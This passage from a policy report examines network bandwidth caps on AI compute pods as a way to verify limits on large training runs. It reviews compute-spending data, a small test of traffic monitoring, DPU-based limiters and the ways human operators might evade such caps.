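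Either cap would have stopped INTELLECT-2 as Prime Intellect ran it. With the smaller updates, the run would fit under the 1 MB/s cap, since sending one update would take less time than a round of training. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the same cap would allow about 580 updates in 90 days. That would be slow but not hopeless, since INTELLECT-2's two weeks had room for only about 900 rounds of 22 minutes. The lower cap would allow about 70 updates, so the developer would have to get much more training out of each. Nobody has published a run that trains a model this large with updates this small over such a slow link.

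The trainer would probably have to fit into a single pod, which is possible with current hardware. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 8 TB of memory for training, and a Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB. The pod's speed would limit only the training, because other pods can generate the attempts. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs can perform about 5 × 10²³ training operations in 90 days. If other pods use 4.5 times as many operations to generate attempts, the run totals 2.8 × 10²⁴, not far below the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3. This total rises with the share of inference, and the boundary cap doesn't limit it as long as the text fits through.

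Exceptions for loading models need more care in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Suppose a rule lets each pod receive 1,342 GB every 48 hours, enough to load DeepSeek-R1 once. The same allowance would carry a hundred small updates, one every 29 minutes. Scher and Thiergart's switch is stricter, because it would let in new parameters only during one short window, and by the next window the attempts would come from a two-day-old model. Limiting the exception to incoming data works well against gradient exchange between pods, but it would not stop pods that generate attempts from receiving updates. It would still slow a trainer inside a capped pod, but not one on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

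A per-chip cap barely affects this traffic, because one ordinary 50 GB/s network card can send all of INTELLECT-2's parameters in just over a second.

### How developers divide their computing

A limit aimed at pre-training matters less if developers do most of their work outside pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

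| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. Final runs include reinforcement learning, so pre-training alone accounts for less than these shares. The estimates are rough. A single video model may make up about 40% of MiniMax's training cost, and without its video models the company's share falls to about 12%. The table also excludes the cost of serving customers.

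Figures that separate pre-training from reinforcement learning are rare. For DeepSeek-V3, all post-training took 0.2% of the chip-hours. By contrast, the coding company Cursor disclosed that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic has published a snapshot of its compute use for one week in July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that research done by AI took about 12% of compute, but neither this figure nor the estimated 6% for safety work shows how much went to pre-training.

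*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown, with 64% for research that improves capabilities and 19% for serving customers. Dean and Larsen made up the numbers to illustrate a form of disclosure.

### Is pre-training still the right target?

The argument for limiting pre-training is that every later step needs a base model. A final pre-training run may take a small share of the budget, but it is usually the largest single job, and a developer can't split it into independent pieces as easily as a batch of math problems. Many of the experiments also prepare for such a run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers these experiments essential before a company commits to long, expensive pre-training. Some of them lose their value if the large run is impossible.

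Critics can point to how much ability developers now add after pre-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan objects in his December 2026 article that this measure does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. His examples, listed in oaoage's Japanese summary *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which have almost the same pre-training loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A bandwidth limit that blocks only pre-training would create the same incentive.

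The same list offers some support for the critics. GPT-4.5, which has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, scores 137. Better pre-training seems to have added about ten points and reinforcement learning about 22, although the models differ in other ways too. The wider trend also favors the critics, as Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best score on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

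The total compute used in training also matters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification that Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ operations for most of the year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning. backslashN considers this bad news for agreements that depend on finding large clusters. A reply on the same page notes that the largest Claude models could still have taken more.

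The protection a boundary cap offers depends on which base models the buyer already has. A tight cap remains a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to surpass the best available base model, because that requires pre-training a new one. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a developer who only wants to improve on those can skip pre-training. The cap restricts that developer less each time someone else publishes a strong base model.

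A government could instead try to limit total research computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as growing with research computing to the power of 0.45. Halving that computing would then slow progress by about 27% if research labor stayed the same. Slow links between pods would not achieve this, because experiments that fit inside a pod would run as before. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job and record whether their inference outputs feed into training. These logs would contain the information a bandwidth meter lacks, but auditors would have to see far more of a company's work to check them.

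## Tests of bandwidth limits on working servers

A meter that counts bytes at the edge of a pod gives an auditor far less information than a log of every job, but it is much simpler to build. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built one and published their measurements in July 2026. Aaron Scher supervised the project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for a switchable cap, so the test is a first check by people who favor the idea.

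### Two servers and four GPUs

The test cluster had two servers, each with two 80 GB A100s. One Ethernet link connected the servers at 100 Gb/s, or 12.5 GB/s, in each direction. The servers had no NVLink, so the two GPUs inside each one exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 GB/s in one direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put this at about a twentieth of the speed in a well-equipped server, but their comparison figure of 600 GB/s counts both directions. The one-way figure is 300 GB/s, about nine times the PCIe speed.

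Each server represented a pod. A small program on each server read the traffic counters and sent a sample every 15 seconds to a database, where another program compared the values with a threshold. For training, the cluster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps and then a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters. Both jobs spread the model over all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange parameters as well as gradients. The inference jobs generated text, images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and five-second videos. To imitate an operator trying to avoid detection, Sarbakysh and Moskvin also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps.

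| Job | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 3.7B | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, otherwise almost none |
| Text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Images | Stable Diffusion XL | Up to about 700 KB/s |
| Video | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses between bursts |

These figures leave out the initial loading of the model, which exceeded the proposed limit of 1 MB/s.

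Images come closest to that limit, with traffic peaking at 700 KB/s. Training traffic, at 2 GB/s, is almost 3,000 times that, so the two are easy to tell apart, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe image traffic as roughly a tenth of training traffic. The limit is a bigger problem because the cluster was generating only one image every two seconds, and at twice that rate, with the same image format, the peaks would reach about 1.4 MB/s. Videos caused less trouble because each one takes so much computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting the limit according to the number of requests and the size of the model's output.

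### What the text result covers

According to the description of the experiment, Llama 2 70B ran on a single server, although the caption of one plot calls the text job "distributed inference", which suggests that the model was spread over both servers. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 GB, which fits into that server's 160 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not say where they placed the image and video models, but they write that all their models fit on one or two GPUs. None of the inference jobs therefore needed both servers, and the link probably carried only requests, results and some background traffic.

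This is how a boundary cap is supposed to work, since each copy of the model stays inside its pod. But the test provides no evidence about models too large for one pod, or about operators who move KV caches between machines.

The plot with that caption shows training traffic of about 1 GB/s, roughly 100,000 times the text traffic. That ratio is close to the 93,000 calculated for DeepSeek-R1 on pods of 72 chips, but the match is largely a coincidence. The Llama model in training was 84 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and the text server was far slower than the chips in the calculation. At half a request per second and about 500 words per answer, the server generated around 330 tokens per second, or 170 per GPU, compared with 10,000 in the calculation.

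If that load produced the 10 kB/s, each token took about 30 bytes, fifteen times the two bytes in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's calculation. At that rate, a rack of 72 busy chips would need more than 20 MB/s for text. It might need less, because background traffic doesn't grow with the load and operators can remove some of the extra data sent with the text. Still, a test in which four old GPUs stayed under 1 MB/s is weak evidence that a current rack could.

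The other limitations matter less for training. Larger models have larger gradients, and faster chips finish each step sooner, so real pods would normally need to exchange much more data per second than these servers did. The servers' lack of NVLink is a bigger problem for conclusions about inference, because operators use such links to answer many users quickly.

### An alert is not a cap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose 1 MB/s as both an alert threshold and an enforced cap. The alert would report suspicious traffic but let it through, while the cap would limit traffic even if no one was monitoring it. They also propose a second alert for more than 2 GB in an hour. They tested DiLoCo only against the alert, not the cap.

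DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, a factor of roughly 100. Exchanging updates every 500 steps should have reduced it by a factor of several hundred, so the two runs may have differed in length or number format. The remaining bursts were still more than ten thousand times as fast as text traffic, and the alert detected them easily. However, the alert did not slow the training, so its value depends on whether someone responds before the run finishes.

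Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that a hard limit of 1 MB/s keeps forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no run under such a limit. Their totals can be used to estimate how such a run would have gone. The last row applies the 73-fold compression from Covenant-72B, which nobody has tested with such infrequent exchanges.

| Run | Data to send | Time without a cap | Time at 1 MB/s |
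|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 TB | 1.4 hours at 2 GB/s | 116 days |
| DiLoCo | 100 GB | 8 to 11 minutes | 28 hours |
| DiLoCo with strong compression | 1.4 GB | Seconds | 23 minutes |

(If the totals count both directions and the cap applies to each separately, the times at 1 MB/s are half as long.)

The 1 MB/s cap would have stopped the ordinary run, but the DiLoCo run would have taken a little over a day, which a determined violator could accept. The cap may still hinder DiLoCo on larger models, because the delay grows with model size. One uncompressed exchange takes about four and a half hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and fifteen and a half days for DeepSeek-R1. But the small experiment can't show that the cap works against DiLoCo in general, and it probably doesn't work for small models.

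The alert is also easier to avoid than the result suggests. A violator could send updates evenly at just under 2 GB per hour, or 0.56 MB/s, instead of in bursts. This would trigger neither alert, and the 100 GB would take about 50 hours to send. A lower hourly threshold would make the transfer take longer, but it would also flag more operators who are honest. A server that sent images at 700 KB/s for an hour would already exceed 2 GB.

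Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a violator could also send data between the 15-second samples and escape the first alert, until the hourly total sets off the second. The Ethernet link can carry 2 GB in 0.16 seconds. An enforced cap doesn't have this weakness, because it acts on the data as it passes and doesn't need precise reports.

### Who controls the limiter

The monitoring software ran on the servers it was supposed to check. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" because an operator could change the reported numbers or stop the program. It also watched only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, so it would have missed traffic on a second network card or the management network.

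In one proposed procedure, the inspector supplies the monitoring program and proposes a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s). The operator can negotiate a higher limit by showing that its inference needs more. The operator must also attest that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the data. In the weakest version, this attestation is only a promise. In a stronger version, security hardware signs the reports, though a valid signature still wouldn't reveal an extra cable. For devices that copy traffic, a related case, nacicankaya requires all data entering or leaving a server to pass through at least one device, and recommends placing several along the same path to detect unexpected routes.

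These weaknesses are acceptable for a company that wants to show good faith to its own government. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy such software in a couple of person-weeks, without buying equipment or revealing what the models are doing. They do not consider it secure enough against an opponent that wants to cheat, let alone a state.

### Amodo's limiter on a network card

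Moving the limiter off the server's processor removes the simplest way to cheat. In 2026 Amodo, a research and development company in Sheffield, built a prototype that uses DPUs, network cards with their own processors, to limit a server tray's bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a success but do not give the bandwidth limit, the speed of the links or the jobs that ran behind the limiter. Their mention is evidence that someone can build such a limiter, but it doesn't show how well inference runs behind one or how badly training does.

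Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested a more demanding job on the same kind of card, NVIDIA's BlueField-3. The card had to compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every packet on a 400 Gb/s link, so that inspectors could later check what had crossed the link. Its encryption circuits reached only about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to travel out of the card's memory and back. Its 16 processor cores were too slow to do the hashing in software. Amodo concluded that the card was not viable for this purpose.

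That failure doesn't cast doubt on the limiter, which only has to count bytes and delay or discard the excess, not process the contents of every packet. Even 162 Gb/s is about 20,000 times a 1 MB/s cap.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (2026) also covers a mode in which the server's own software has no access to the DPU's management functions. An operator with full control of the server could then no longer switch off the limiter from there. But the limit is still a setting, which an administrator can set and change with ordinary configuration commands, according to NVIDIA's instructions for BlueField cards. Inspectors would therefore need to hold the administrator's credentials and make sure that nobody replaced the card or connected a cable that bypassed it.

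A bandwidth limit may be easier to enforce on newer trays. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin trays, the BlueField-4 DPU can manage the ConnectX-9 network cards over dedicated connections. One DPU might therefore enforce a limit for the whole tray, though somebody would have to test whether it controls all the traffic. NVLink would still connect the tray to the rest of its rack at full speed, so the pod would be the whole rack.

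Nobody has published a test of either prototype against skilled attackers. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton proposes that the UK's AI Security Institute try to disguise training as inference in a pilot system that Amodo is building. Milton runs Amodo and acknowledges a stake in the field's growth. Milton also estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on technology for verifying AI agreements, which may explain why nobody has run such a test yet.

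### A cap for a fully loaded rack

A third project based its cap on the traffic of a busy rack instead of a small test cluster, and its cap was much higher. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* considers a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs serving a model with an assumed 6 trillion parameters. The rack could read at most about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with the usual packaging. Prompts full of images could raise it to 60 MB/s. To leave at least a twofold margin, Lucid Computing recommends a cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.

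That is 125 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit, so the design needs other obstacles to training. One is the memory that training requires. The forbidden model would have 60 trillion parameters, and training it would take at least 480 TB, the memory of 36 racks, so a violator would have to split each copy of the model across racks. The other obstacle is a router that sends every incoming request to a random pod. With a hundred pods, a message meant for the next stage of a pipeline has a 1% chance of reaching the right one.

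Lucid Computing estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as much GPU time as in a normal cluster. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis. The company has not yet built the system or let anyone attack it, but a proof of concept is in preparation.

The design would be much less effective against smaller models, as Lucid Computing partly concedes. Training DeepSeek-R1 takes about 8 TB of memory, which fits in the rack's 13.5 TB. Updates compressed as in Covenant-72B would average 61 MB/s per pod, well under the cap. Random routing wouldn't help much, because in DiLoCo every pod needs the same combined update. The violator would still have to combine and recompress the updates outside the pods, or the incoming data would exceed the cap.

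Random routing also burdens honest operators heavily. A returning user usually lands in a different pod, so the operator loses the benefit of stored KV caches, which coding agents depend on most. Web searches and code execution would also have to move out of the pods. Lucid Computing says the most burdensome requirement for developers is restricting pods to inference alone, and a proof of concept should measure that burden as carefully as the slowdown of training.

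### What a test of a permanent cap would need

The traffic measurements apply to both removable and permanent limits. If fixed circuits held a server's outgoing data to 1 MB/s, the text from the July test would pass and ordinary training would stall, just as with a software limit. But nobody can raise a permanent limit later, so its manufacturer has to know several years ahead how much bandwidth inference will need. None of these projects measured even how much a full rack needs now.

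Researchers could fill much of this gap without new chips. To learn how a cap affects performance, they can use software to limit bandwidth on ordinary hardware, because they have no reason to bypass their own limit. The test would need pods with fast internal links, models that nearly fill the pods' memory, and inference at full load, including images and long agent sessions. Researchers would also need to train a model under an enforced cap, using the best available compression, and compare it with one trained normally. In the July test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured how much data DiLoCo moved but published no such comparison.

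To test a per-chip cap, experimenters would have to reduce the bandwidth of every GPU, including its links inside the server, rather than only slow the connection between servers. They would also have to run the same jobs at several speeds. Such a test would also provide the controlled comparison that is missing for the H800.

Testing whether a permanent cap stays in place requires real capped chips rather than a software imitation. Attackers would need physical possession of the chips and enough samples to destroy some. They should try to load old or altered firmware, reactivate disabled links and send data by other routes. The most useful results would be the cost of unlocking the first chip and the cost of unlocking each later one, which should be far lower if the attack works through firmware. A test for a treaty with regular inspections could instead check whether the attackers leave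 traces that inspectors reliably find.

The H800 is the closest case to a field test of a lasting cap. DeepSeek's published account describes how its engineers adapted to the reduced NVLink bandwidth and does not mention restoring it. This is weak evidence that the cap was secure, because adapting the software took so little effort that DeepSeek had no strong reason to tamper with the chips. Buyers would have a much stronger reason to do so if a cap were tight enough to block training.
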